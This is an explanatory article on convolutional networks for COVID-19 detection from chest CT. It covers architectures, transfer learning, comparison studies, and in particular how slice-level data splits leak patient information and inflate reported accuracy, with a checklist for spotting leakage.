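Zhao, Jiang and Qiu (2021), in *Deep learning for COVID-19 detection based on CT images*, trained the same network on inputs 128, 224, 384 and 480 pixels wide and found that accuracy rose with resolution. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with disease, because their test images came from the same collections as their training images, and higher-resolution images also preserve more of the texture peculiar to a scanner.

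He and colleagues also reduced the number of slices, keeping 32 from each scan in Clean-CC-CCII, where the average scan has 85. For testing, they took slices at equal intervals from the middle outwards. For training, they drew slices at random, so the network received a slightly different version of each scan every time. Groups often add variation by rotating, flipping or shifting the training images, which is called data augmentation. This makes the network less dependent on the patient's exact position, but it adds no new patients.

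### One filter at the edge of a hazy patch

The values below are an invented example, in HU, with healthy lung on the left and a ground-glass opacity starting at the fourth column.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −860 | −850 | −840 | −620 | −600 | −610 |
| −850 | −860 | −830 | −610 | −590 | −600 |
| −870 | −850 | −820 | −600 | −610 | −600 |

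A 3×3 filter is a grid of nine weights. The one used here has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. To apply it, the computer lays the grid over nine values, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it and adds the products. With the filter over columns 2 to 4, the result is

(−620 − 610 − 600) − (−850 − 860 − 850) = −1,830 + 2,560 = 730

The computer then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. Columns 1 to 3 give 90, columns 3 to 5 give 690 and columns 4 to 6 give 20. The result is large at the edge of the opacity and small on either side, where neighbouring values are similar. Sliding one filter over a whole slice to produce a map of these results is called convolution.

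A network would use the rescaled values, so its four results would be smaller by a factor of 1,400, at 0.06, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.01. It then adds a constant, called the bias, and replaces negative results with zero. With a bias of −0.2, the four numbers become 0, 0.32, 0.29 and 0, so only the edge remains. Without a step like replacing negatives with zero, any number of stacked convolutions would be equivalent to a single larger one.

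This filter cannot identify a ground-glass opacity, because it would also respond to blood vessels and to the border between lung and chest wall, where the result would be about 1.9, far higher than at the edge of the haze. A filter with nine weights of 1/9 averages the values beneath it. On the original values, it gives −848 over columns 1 to 3 and −604 over columns 4 to 6. The network needs both kinds of result to separate a hazy area from a sharp boundary.

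Scanner settings also affect the two filters differently. As the opening section described, one family of reconstruction kernels gave values about 50 HU lower than another. A uniform 50 HU shift doesn't change the edge filter's output, because its weights add up to zero, but it moves the average by the full amount. How much scanner differences affect the prediction therefore depends partly on which filters the network has learned.

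### From edges to larger patterns

The second layer applies its filters to the maps from the first, so each of its results combines 3×3 first-layer results and covers 5×5 pixels of the image. Each result from a third layer covers 7×7. Pooling makes this area grow faster. The computer divides a map into small squares, usually 2×2, and keeps only the largest or the average value from each. After two convolutions, a pooling step, two more convolutions, another pooling step and two final convolutions, each result covers 32×32 pixels. That is about 5 cm of the patient on the 224-pixel slice described above and about 2 cm on the original 512-pixel slice.

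A second-layer filter might combine a dark-to-light edge with an adjacent light-to-dark edge and so respond to thin lines. A later filter might combine crossing lines with raised density, which is roughly the pattern radiologists call crazy paving. Training forms the filters by adjusting their weights to reduce errors, and the resulting features rarely match radiological terms this closely.

After the last convolution, most networks pool each map down to one number, giving a fixed-length list of features. *A Deep Learning Ensemble Approach for Automated COVID-19 Detection* (Zazzaro, Martone and colleagues, 2021) compared 26 published networks whose lists ranged from about 500 to 2,500 numbers per image.

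The final layer gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the scores are 2.0 for COVID-19, 0.5 for other pneumonia and −1.0 for normal lungs, the probabilities are 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. In training, the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Here it is 0.24 if the patient has COVID-19 and 1.74 if the patient has another pneumonia. An algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty and changes all the weights slightly to reduce it.

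### The patient's label and the slice's label

This procedure needs a correct label for every slice used in training, but hospitals label whole patients. Pneumonia may occupy only part of the lung, and slices from the top and bottom of the scan may contain hardly any lung. Labeling every slice from a patient "COVID-19" can therefore mislabel most of a scan, as it would for the mildest cases in COVID-CT-MD.

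When every slice is given its patient's diagnosis as a label, the resulting errors are systematic and do not average out. A clear slice from an infected patient looks like one from a healthy patient but carries the opposite label. The network can reduce its penalty on such slices only by predicting the more common label or by finding some other difference between the patients, such as body shape or the scanner. Training on every slice therefore rewards the wrong features, even when every patient's diagnosis is correct.

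One remedy is to train only on slices marked as abnormal, as Gunraj and colleagues did. A radiologist or another program must then select those slices, both for training and whenever a hospital uses the network. The alternative is to use each whole scan as one training example.

### Single slices, whole scans and pooled slices

A two-dimensional (2D) network classifies one slice at a time. Each scan supplies many training images, and the network runs on modest computers and can start from filters trained on photographs. However, a doctor needs a result for the whole patient, so the slice results must be combined. Suppose a network wrongly flags 1% of healthy slices, and a hospital calls a patient positive if any slice is positive. If each scan had 260 slices and their errors were independent, 93% of healthy patients would get a false alarm. The figure would be lower in practice because neighbouring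 slices resemble each other, but slice accuracy can still be a very misleading guide to patient accuracy.

A three-dimensional (3D) network uses filters that also extend through the stack of slices, typically 3×3×3 voxels with 27 weights. It can detect that a blood vessel continues from slice to slice, whereas a vessel in cross-section may look like a small spot on a single image. *Region of Interest Aware 3D ResNet for Classification of COVID 19* points out that it also needs no slice labels. However, each scan becomes a single training example, and the computation is heavy. In the German comparison, the 3D network took more than 15 hours to train and a 2D network called DenseNet121 took about two, although the 3D network had only a tenth as many weights. Researchers often shrink the scans to reduce the computation.

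A third design applies a 2D network to every slice and then combines the features. Li, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia*, built the best-known example, COVNet. It works in four steps:

1. A ResNet-50, a 50-layer network originally designed for photographs, extracts the same list of features from each slice. All slices share one set of weights, so adding slices adds no weights.
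2. For each feature, the computer keeps the largest value found on any slice. If three slices have the features (0.1, 0.0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6), the result for the scan is (0.8, 0.6).
3. A final layer turns this single list into probabilities for COVID-19, community-acquired pneumonia and no pneumonia.
4. Training compares the probabilities with the patient's label, so no slice needs a label of its own.

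Taking the maximum suits a disease that may occupy only a few slices. If a feature has the value 0.8 on 10 slices and 0 on the other 250, the maximum is 0.8 and the average is 0.03. The maximum ignores the order of the slices, so the scans with out-of-order slices in CC-CCII would do no harm, but the network cannot use the continuity between neighbouring slices. The maximum also discards the number of affected slices, and one odd slice can determine a feature for the whole patient.

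Li and colleagues collected 4,352 scans of 3,322 patients from six hospitals. On a separate test set, their network, COVNet, detected 114 of 127 COVID-19 scans (90% sensitivity) and correctly ruled out COVID-19 in 294 of 307 others (96% specificity), with an AUC of 0.96. Of those 307 controls, 175 had community-acquired pneumonia and 132 had no pneumonia, which made them comparatively easy to tell apart from COVID-19.

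### Starting from photographs

Training millions of weights from random starting values takes a lot of data. Most groups therefore use transfer learning and begin with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They hope that filters that detect edges and textures in photographs also work on CT.

Transfer learning takes less computation when the filters stay frozen. Researchers remove the network's final layer, run the CT images through the rest and train a simple classifier on the resulting features. A ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights, but a new final layer for three classes has only about 6,000. Zazzaro and colleagues used a classifier with no weights, which gives each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features.

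On the enlarged São Paulo collection, the accuracy of the group's 26 frozen networks ranged from 77% to 97%. A majority vote among the best 25 reached 99%, and the whole procedure ran on a laptop without a separate graphics card. These accuracies are weak evidence of how well the method detects COVID-19, because the group divided the data by image, and the training image most similar to a test image may well have been a neighbouring slice from the same patient.

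Even the ranking of the networks is doubtful. Zazzaro and colleagues did not preprocess the images, but the networks expect inputs scaled in different ways. The standard TensorFlow versions of the four that did worst in cross-validation all expect values between −1 and 1, so their low scores may be due more to unsuitable input than to poor design.

The other form of transfer learning is fine-tuning, in which researchers replace the final layer and continue training the whole network on CT scans, usually in small steps so that the existing filters change gradually. Fine-tuning adapts the features to the new images but needs more data and computation.

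Zhao and colleagues directly tested whether the photographs help. They trained the same 50-layer network from different starting points on COVIDx CT-2A, an enlarged successor to COVIDx-CT with 194,922 slices from 3,745 patients.

| Starting point | Photographs used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 1.28 million | 98.8% |
| ImageNet, 21,000 categories | 14.2 million | 99.3% |

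The larger photograph collection cut the error rate from 2.3% to 0.7%. In another run, the first and last rows scored 97.9% and 99.2%, so the difference is larger than the variation between the two runs. Adding a round of training on other photographs before the CT images did not improve the results.

The comparison may still overstate the benefit of pretraining. Every network trained for 10,000 steps of 64 images, or just over three passes through the whole collection. A network that starts from random weights usually needs longer, so more training could have narrowed the gap. The test set also came from the same collections as the training set, so the comparison doesn't show whether pretraining helps with scans from elsewhere.

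Pretraining should matter most when CT images are scarce. The network pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection reached 94.8% with 100 training images per class and 98.0% with 1,000. Zhao and colleagues report no randomly started network trained on the same small samples, so these results don't show how much pretraining helped. The images were also drawn at random from thousands of patients, so they are far more varied than the 100 slices from a handful of people that a small hospital would have.

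It is also unclear how well features learned from photographs transfer to CT. Photographs have three colour channels and show animals and objects, while CT has one grey channel whose absolute values have a physical meaning. Early filters for edges probably transfer well, but later filters, which respond to larger patterns in photographs, are less obviously relevant to pneumonia. Pretraining seems a reasonable default, but Zhao and colleagues' evidence supports a gain of one or two percentage points on familiar data, not better performance in a new hospital.

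### Comparing the architectures

An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers, filters and connections. He and colleagues compared five 3D architectures on three public datasets. Three of the architectures were existing designs, and the other two, CovidNet3D-S and CovidNet3D-L, came from an automated search among about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements. The search took about two hours per dataset on four graphics processors.

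| Network | Size | Clean-CC-CCII | MosMedData | COVID-CTset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet3D101 | 325 MB | 85.5% | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| DenseNet3D121 | 43 MB | 87.0% | 79.6% | 91.9% |
| MC3_18 | 44 MB | 86.2% | 80.4% | 92.6% |
| CovidNet3D-S | 8–12 MB | 88.6% | 81.2% | 94.3% |
| CovidNet3D-L | 53–63 MB | 88.7% | 82.3% | 96.9% |

CovidNet3D-L came first on every dataset, but the margins are small. COVID-CTset has only 124 test scans, so CovidNet3D-L's three-point lead over ResNet3D101 there is about four scans. He and colleagues also found that the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, greatly affected the results of their own networks, so one run of each network is not enough to reliably rank designs a point or two apart. The reduction in size is more convincing, since CovidNet3D-S was at least 26 times smaller than ResNet3D101 and about as accurate.

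COVIDNet-CT, the 2D network by Gunraj and colleagues, also came from an automated search. They searched for a compact design with at least 95% sensitivity and at least 95% positive predictive value (the share of positive calls that are correct) for COVID-19 on the validation set. The resulting network compresses its feature maps, then applies a separate spatial filter to each one, which takes far fewer calculations than filtering all the maps together.

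COVIDNet-CT, whose design was automated, had 1.4 million weights, 94% fewer than ResNet-50. It reached 99.1% accuracy on the COVIDx-CT test slices, compared with 98.7% for ResNet-50, but a 0.4-point advantage on preselected slices is weak evidence that it was better at recognising COVID-19.

The original network did much worse on the enlarged collection. Zhao and colleagues list its accuracy there as 94.5%, and its sensitivity for COVID-19 fell to 80.2%, from 97.3% on its first test set. Their ordinary ResNet, trained from random weights, reached 97.9% accuracy, so the specialised design had no lasting advantage over a standard one with suitable training.

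In 2026, Weber-Hamacher and colleagues compared networks on a harder task, distinguishing 150 patients with COVID-19 from 150 with other pneumonia. The scans came from university hospitals in Cologne, Frankfurt and Heidelberg. DenseNet121 reached 71% test accuracy, a small 3D network 69% and the 20-layer ResNet20 68%. DenseNet121 and ResNet20 are 2D networks, and they received all 64 slices of a scan as input channels, like the three colour channels of a photograph, so their first layer merged the whole depth of the scan.

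The group also cut each scan into blocks, trained a small network on each block and combined the predictions with another small network. With 16 blocks, DenseNet121 rose to 76% and the 3D network to 75%, while ResNet20 fell to 66%. Using 32 blocks and eight processors reduced the 3D network's training time from more than 15 hours to 29 minutes.

The time savings are large enough to trust, but the accuracy figures are unreliable because the test set was only 30 scans, a tenth of the data. Each scan changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and the three original networks differ by less than that. Some published figures, such as 76.03%, do not match any whole number of correct scans out of 30, and the paper does not explain whether they are averages.

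*Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans*, a larger study by an overlapping group, retrained COVNet and two 3D networks, DeCoVNet and AD3D-MIL, on the same 991 scans from China and Germany. Its test set had 600 scans from six centres. AD3D-MIL has an attention module, which learns how much weight to give different parts of the scan.

| Network | Design | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
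|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVNet | Pooled 2D slices | 80.9% | 76.6% | 67.8% | 85.7% |
| DeCoVNet | 3D | 82.0% | 75.1% | 61.2% | 89.7% |
| AD3D-MIL | 3D with attention | 84.3% | 73.9% | 57.7% | 90.8% |

The designs ranked in the opposite order on the test set from validation, so selecting by validation score would have picked the design that did worst on the test scans. The study concluded that performance depended far more on the training data than on the architecture.

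In He and colleagues' experiments, accuracy varied by three to five points between networks on the same dataset, but by 12 to 15 points when the same network was used on different datasets. The larger gap was between MosMedData and COVID-CTset. The type of control cannot explain it, because the controls in both datasets were scans that He and colleagues labelled normal. They suspected that the conversion to PNG and MosMedData's surplus of positive scans were responsible. Input size also varied, from 128 × 128 pixels for Clean-CC-CCII to 512 × 512 for COVID-CTset, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, since MosMedData had larger inputs than Clean-CC-CCII and lower scores.

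COVNet is the clearest example of how accuracy depends on the data. On the test set of Li and colleagues, it separated COVID-19 from everything else with 94% accuracy. After retraining on the Chinese and German scans, the same design reached only 76.6%, the best test accuracy of the three networks in that study. The second task was harder because every control had pneumonia, and its training set was less than a quarter the size of the whole collection used for the first result.

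## Dividing the data by patient instead of by slice

The accuracies in the previous section depend on how the researchers divided their images into training and test data. A slice-level split assigns each slice at random, so most patients have slices in both sets. A patient-level split keeps all of a patient's slices in the same set. Doctors need to know how a network will perform on a new patient, and only the patient-level split measures that. The slice-level split causes data leakage, which means that information about the test data reaches the model during training.

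### Why neighbouring slices give the answer away

Neighbouring slices show nearly the same piece of lung, with the ribs and blood vessels in almost the same places. They also share the scanner, its settings and the patient's posture.

If a researcher randomly puts 80% of the slices into the training set, a test slice from the middle of a scan has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of having neither of its immediate neighbours there. The other 96% of such slices have at least one near-copy in the training data, usually with the same label. For a test slice from a patient with 21 slices, the São Paulo average, the chance that all 20 of the patient's other slices are missing from the training set is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

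When slices from the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a network can classify the test slices correctly without learning anything about the disease. Training reinforces any feature that separates the labels in the training slices. An old scar or a curved spine can do this as well as ground-glass opacity, because it identifies a patient whose label is in the training data. The same scar in a test slice then leads the network to the right answer, but a similar scar in a new patient doesn't indicate whether that patient has COVID-19.

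Parsarad and colleagues plotted CT slices from ten randomly chosen people using t-SNE, a method that places images with similar features close together on a flat map. The slices formed ten separate clusters, one per person, while infected and healthy slices were hard to tell apart. t-SNE tends to exaggerate clusters, so the map shows that slices from the same patient resemble each other but doesn't measure how much.

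### One model under three protocols

Silva, Luz and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning*, measured the effect on the São Paulo slices. The best published accuracy was 97.4% on that collection but 86.0% on COVID-CT, and they wanted to know whether the testing protocol explained the gap. They first trained an EfficientNet-family network under the protocol of Soares and colleagues. It reached 99.0% accuracy, which they considered inflated.

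They then used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains the network five times, each time testing it on a different part. They did this in three ways:

- **Random:** each slice goes into one of the five parts at random.
- **Slice:** all of a patient's slices go into the same part, and the network's answer for each slice counts separately.
- **Voting:** the division by patient stays the same, but the slices vote and each patient receives one diagnosis.

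| Measure | Random | Slice | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% ± 0.4 | 86.6% ± 10.1 | 89.6% ± 5.1 |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 94.8% ± 4.5 | 92.0% ± 10.0 |
| Precision | 98.4% ± 0.6 | 79.7% ± 20.9 | 77.5% ± 23.3 |

Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and the ± figures give the spread across the five rounds.

Only the division of the data differed between the random and slice protocols, but the error rate rose from 1.5% to 13.4% under the slice protocol. Most of the additional errors were false alarms, since sensitivity stayed near 95% while precision dropped to about 80%. The controls in this collection had other lung diseases, which the network often mistook for COVID-19 when patients were kept apart, a clinically important weakness that the random protocol had hidden.

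The increase in spread from 0.4 to 10.1 points is also informative. Each round tests about 496 slices but only 24 patients. If a network has the same chance p of being right on each of n independent cases, its accuracy varies between test sets with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The binomial standard deviation is 0.5 points for 496 independent slices at 98.5% accuracy, close to the observed 0.4. For 24 patients at 86.6%, it is 7 points, much nearer the observed 10.1 than an estimate that treats slices as independent would be. The network therefore tends to get a patient's slices right or wrong together, and a single difficult patient can shift a round's accuracy by about four points. The small spread under the random protocol shows only that the score hardly depends on which slices of the same 120 people end up in the test set.

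Such a wide spread also makes small differences hard to interpret. Voting raised accuracy by three points but slightly lowered sensitivity and precision, so it's unclear from this experiment whether voting helps. The reported precision of 77.5% is also oddly low. With equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, 89.6% accuracy and 92.0% sensitivity would imply a precision of about 88%, so some rounds probably had many more controls than infected patients.

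The abstract of the published version warns that having a patient in both sets "may produce misleading results" and emphasises a fall in accuracy from 87.68% to 56.16% on images from another dataset, but it does not give the three accuracies. *CNN Filter Learning from Drawn Markers for the Detection of Suggestive Signs* (2021) cites the published study and gives 89% for the study's voting method on new images from the same dataset, which agrees with the 89.6% in the table.

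### Nine networks on the ISFCT dataset

Parsarad and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ISFCT, their own collection from a radiology centre in Isfahan, Iran. It contains 43,399 slices from 178 people with COVID-19 and 39,767 slices from 156 healthy people. They tested five standard networks pretrained on ImageNet and two published COVID-19 networks. One of the published networks builds on NASNet and had reached 99.6% accuracy on its creators' own data. The other, COVID-Net, came from chest X-ray research. They also built two shallow networks, M1-COVID with three convolutional layers and M2-COVID with five.

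| Network | Slice-level accuracy | Patient-level accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 84% | 59% | 25 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 52% | 44% | 8 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 50% | 48% | 2 |
| VGG16 | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| NASNet-based | 94% | 66% | 28 |
| MobileNet | 52% | 49% | 3 |
| COVID-Net | 99% | 60% | 39 |
| M1-COVID | 99% | 58% | 41 |
| M2-COVID | 99% | 61% | 38 |

The three networks that scored 99% under the slice-level split scored only about 60% under the patient-level split, where guessing would give roughly 50%. Under the slice-level split, a network with three convolutional layers also scored about as well as the much more complex COVID-Net. Parsarad and colleagues concluded that many published accuracies are high because of leakage rather than network design.

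Some rows are unreliable. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them, but Parsarad and colleagues report 84% accuracy for ResNet50V2 under the slice-level split, with 46% sensitivity and 76% specificity. M1-COVID has the same problem under the patient-level split, with 58% accuracy, 40% sensitivity and 56% specificity. The patient-level rows for COVID-Net and M2-COVID are internally consistent and show the same sharp drop in performance. The EfficientNets and MobileNet learned almost nothing under either split, possibly because the group scaled the images in a way that did not suit these networks.

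The patient-level figures probably underestimate what a CNN could do on this dataset, because the group had only a few hundred people to train on and froze the filters of the standard networks. High scores are also possible without leakage. COVIDNet-CT reached 99.1% on data divided by patient, though its developers had preselected the slices. Every network that Parsarad and colleagues tried on a public collection already divided by patient exceeded 86%, but they judged the collection's images too easy to be representative of hospital scans.

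They also classified 11 published studies by how each split its data, and counted nine as slice-level. That count may be too high because it includes Zhao and colleagues, whose dataset is an enlarged version of COVIDx-CT, which was split by patient.

### Removing the disease from the data

The drop in accuracy between the two splits doesn't prove that the networks recognised patients, because unusual patients could also make a patient-level test harder. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, isolated the effect of recognising patients by making the labels meaningless.

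Researchers took brain MRI scans of 200 people, half with Alzheimer's disease and half healthy, from the public OASIS collection. From each scan they kept the eight slices with the most varied grey levels. They then gave each person a random label, "patient" or "healthy", which applied to all eight slices. Nothing in a brain image can predict a random label for a new person, so a sound test should give about 50% accuracy.

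The three networks scored between 49% and 53% with a patient-level split, and between 94% and 96% with a slice-level split. They could only have reached the higher scores by recognising individual patients and recalling their labels.

The group repeated the comparison with real labels on several datasets. The table gives the range across the three networks.

| Dataset | People | Labels | Slice-level accuracy | Patient-level accuracy |
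|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | Random | 94–96% | 49–53% |
| OASIS | 200 | Alzheimer's disease | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| ADNI | 200 | Alzheimer's disease | 95–97% | 66–70% |
| PPMI | 200 | Parkinson's disease | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| OASIS, ten small samples | 34 each | Alzheimer's disease | 99% | 54–57% |
| Versilia | 34 | Parkinson's disease | 93–98% | 43–54% |

On the PPMI scans, the networks scored about 95% accuracy with a slice-level split but could not detect Parkinson's disease in people they had not been trained on. The slice-level scores are too similar across the table to show which labels were real.

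Leakage inflated the scores most in small datasets. In OASIS, cutting the number of people from 200 to 34 lowered accuracy when the data were split by patient but raised it to 99% when they were split by slice. A network trained on fewer people has less chance to learn the disease and fewer individuals to memorise. Groups with little data therefore get the most misleading estimates, although they most need realistic ones.

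Yagis and colleagues point out that their networks overfitted, meaning they fitted the training images far better than new ones. Better training might have raised the patient-level scores and narrowed the gap for the real labels, but not for the random ones, because random labels can't be predicted for new patients.

The same problem can occur with chest CT. In *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?*, Ashames, Demir and colleagues (2024) classified lung nodules as benign or malignant. Networks trained after the images were divided at random did poorly on new patients, while networks trained with each patient's images kept in a single set held their accuracy. The researchers warn that random division may cause a network to "learn the patient instead of the malignancy markers".

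The effect of leakage also depends on the difficulty of the task. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, studied optical coherence tomography, which images tissue with light. Its neighbouring slices look alike in structure and noise. For breast tissue, accuracy was 97.8% with a split by image and 93.5% with a split by patient or scan. For one set of retinal images, the same change in the split lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 60.3%. They suggest that leakage adds little when the task is easy, since the network already gets most cases right. This may help explain why accuracy fell by 12 points in São Paulo and by about 40 in Isfahan.

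### Does the error persist?

Researchers continued to divide images without regard to patients after these warnings. *A Hybrid Deep Learning CNN Model for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection*, from January 2025, reports 98.93% accuracy on the São Paulo dataset. It uses 85% of the images for training and 15% for testing, and describes no separation of patients. The test set has 373 images, which is 15% of 2,481 rounded up, as a random division of images would give. A division by patient would rarely produce exactly that number, because all of a patient's slices must go into the same set. If the division was random, the result should be compared with the 98.5% that Silva and colleagues obtained with random slices, and it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new patients.

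*A Flexible Multi-Channel Deep Network Leveraging Texture and Spatial Features*, published in August 2025, holds out about 30% of the images in COVID-CT for testing. It describes the 349 positive images as coming from 349 patients, although Yang and colleagues counted 216. If every image came from a different patient, there would be no reason to check for patients shared between the training and test sets. The leakage is probably smaller than in the São Paulo dataset, because COVID-CT has only 1.6 images per infected patient. In May 2026, *A Comprehensive Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for COVID-19 Classification* still described the São Paulo slices as 2,481 CT scans, which obscures that they come from 120 people.

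Other recent work avoids the error. *Multi Source COVID-19 Detection via Kernel-Density-based Slice Sampling* (2025) was an entry in a challenge that divided its data by whole scan, with 1,223 scans for training and 308 for validation. The organisers withheld the labels of another 1,488 test scans, so entrants could not tune their models on them. *Synergistic fusion of a multilevel visual transformer in CNN* (May 2026) used 5,471 scans from 2,789 patients and kept all of each patient's scans on one side of the split. These examples don't show how common leakage still is in COVID-19 research.

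For Alzheimer's disease, there is at least an estimate. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and sorted them by risk of leakage:

- **Low risk:** 27 studies that confirmed a split by person reported accuracies of 66–90%, with an average of 78.5%.
- **Moderate risk:** 11 studies with unclear descriptions reported 85–96%, with an average of 91.3%.
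- **High risk:** the remaining six studies reported 95–99%.

The studies differ in data and task, so leakage may not explain all of the difference. Still, the high scores in the moderate-risk group suggest that some of the studies with unclear descriptions had leakage.

The share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The earlier period contains only three studies, so the improvement is less certain than it looks. The reviewers also excluded papers that described their methods in too little detail, and those may include some of the worst cases.

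In their September 2026 review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani extend the rule beyond images. Data from repeated visits, short segments of a heart or brain recording, and altered copies of one image all carry information about the person they came from, so everything from one person belongs on the same side of the split.

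### How to find leakage in a paper

A reader can often find leakage from the methods section alone, using these checks:

1. **Find the unit of the split.** Look for the number of patients in the training, validation and test sets. If a paper gives only image counts, and the test set is a round percentage of all images, the split was probably random. Take care with "split by scan" too, because some patients have several scans, as in CC-CCII.

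2. **Look for duplicates.** A correct split fails if the same image or patient appears twice under different names, as can happen when researchers merge datasets that share a source. Tampu and colleagues found a 92% overlap between the training and test sets of one popular version of a retinal dataset. A network scored 91% on that division and 67% when they separated the patients. *Synergistic fusion of a multilevel visual transformer in CNN* used metadata to search for duplicates, but this cannot work for pictures copied from PDF files, which have lost their scanner data. For those, researchers have to compare the images themselves.

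3. **Check when augmentation took place.** Researchers should split the data before they augment it. In their deliberately unfair comparison, Ashames and colleagues turned 1,222 nodule images into 6,110 by adding four slightly rotated copies of each, then divided them at random. With 64% of the images in the training set, about 98% of test images had another version of the same picture there. Oversampling, which repeats cases from the smaller class to balance the data, causes the same problem if it comes before the split.

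4. **Check what the preprocessing used.** Some methods rescale images by the average and spread of the whole dataset, or select the features that best predict the label. If the calculation includes the test images, information about them enters the model. Researchers should do these calculations on the training data and apply the result unchanged to the test data.

5. **Ask which data chose the final model.** A paper should describe a validation set separate from the test set. *A Hybrid Deep Learning CNN Model for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* describes only training and test images, but its researchers stopped training and kept the best version according to "validation loss". Unless they set aside some training images without mentioning it, the test images helped choose the model. Ashames and colleagues' patient-level procedure has a subtler weakness. They drew new validation patients at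 each pass through the data, so the network could already have trained on those patients in an earlier pass.

6. **Examine the results.** An accuracy near 99% with a very small spread, from a dataset of about 100 patients, deserves suspicion. So does a group of very different networks that all score about the same. Neither is proof, because an easy dataset can produce both.

If the code and data are public, a reader can also repeat the random-label experiment. All slices from one patient must get the same random label, as in the work of Yagis and colleagues, because recognising the patient would not help the network if each slice had its own. With patient-level labels, a score well above 50% on two balanced classes suggests leakage. Tampu and colleagues tried random labels as an automatic test for leakage on their retinal and breast images. The result for the dataset with 92% overlap suggested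 leakage but was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.071). They concluded that the method needs more research before anyone relies on it to detect leakage automatically.

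## Deciding how many patients are needed and reporting the uncertainty

Dividing the data by patient often shows that a dataset is much smaller than its image count suggests. A network trained on too few patients learns accidental features of that group. Researchers also need enough test patients to tell how well the network works. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates a 2019 tool for judging the risk of bias in prediction models so that it also covers artificial intelligence. It assesses a model's development and evaluation separately, and each needs its own patient count.

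### Many weights and few patients

Overfitting is easiest to see with very few patients. Suppose a network computes 1,000 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with COVID-19, each present in half of all people. Among five infected patients and five controls, each feature has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. About two of the 1,000 will do so, and nothing in the data from these ten people would show that they are useless. With 20 patients in each group, the chance for each feature falls to about 1 in 550 billion. Real networks can overfit much larger groups because they also combine weaker features. Yagis and colleagues' networks learned random labels for 200 people.

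To limit overfitting, statisticians have long set a minimum number of cases per parameter, meaning each number the model estimates from the data. Reviewers who used the 2019 version of PROBAST to assess 62 COVID-19 imaging papers asked for at least 20 cases per variable. Applying that rule to every weight of a ResNet-50 would require about 470 million COVID-19 patients. Even COVIDNet-CT, with 1.4 million weights, would need 28 million.

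The rule makes more sense for regression, where the data alone must determine each coefficient. A CNN's weights are more constrained, because the network applies the same filter to every part of the image, the weights often start from values learned on photographs, and researchers can stop training before the network has memorised its cases. It is also unclear which weights to count. If researchers train only the final layer of a ResNet-50, the count drops to about 6,000, although the network is the same size. The reviewers themselves doubted the rule, because deep networks often work well on new data despite having far more weights than training cases.

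But network size matters when data are scarce. *Detection of Severe Lung Infection on Chest Radiographs of COVID-19 Patients* compared two networks on X-rays. The smaller one, Inception-v1, trained adequately on a small dataset, while the much larger Inception-v4 was unstable. With a larger training set, Inception-v4 performed better than Inception-v1.

The reviewers used fixed thresholds instead of a count per weight. On the question of sample size, they rated a model trained on fewer than 500 COVID-19 images as having a high risk of bias, and one trained on more than 2,000 as having a low risk. These thresholds catch the extreme cases and are easy to apply, even to papers that report only image counts, but they count images when they should count patients. COVID-CTset passes easily although its positive images come from only 95 patients, while COVID-CT fails with images from 216. A threshold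 in patients would reverse that order. The reviewers limited the effect of this flaw by making sample size one of nine questions about the analysis.

### What more training data buys

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training DenseNet-169 on 118 positive images from COVID-CT and then on all 349. They reported accuracy and the F1 score, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). These two figures give the approximate counts in the last two columns.

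| Positive training images | Accuracy | AUC | COVID-19 slices detected | Other slices correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 57.8% | 0.75 | 41 of 173 | 156 of 168 |
| 349 | 79.5% | 0.90 | 111 of 173 | 160 of 168 |

Almost all of the improvement is in sensitivity, perhaps partly because the larger training set was more balanced. Yang and colleagues used the same negative images both times, so the smaller set had about four negatives per positive and the larger set had 1.3. A network trained on mostly negative images tends to classify new images as negative. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, also rose, so balance alone is unlikely to explain the gain.

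The experiment is good evidence that 118 of these images were too few, and ResNet-50 improved similarly, from 60.4% to 77.4%. But the experiment can't show how many images would be enough. The 70 additional COVID-19 slices that DenseNet-169 detected all came from the four infected patients in the test set, who contributed about 43 slices each, so better recognition of just two of them could account for the whole gain.

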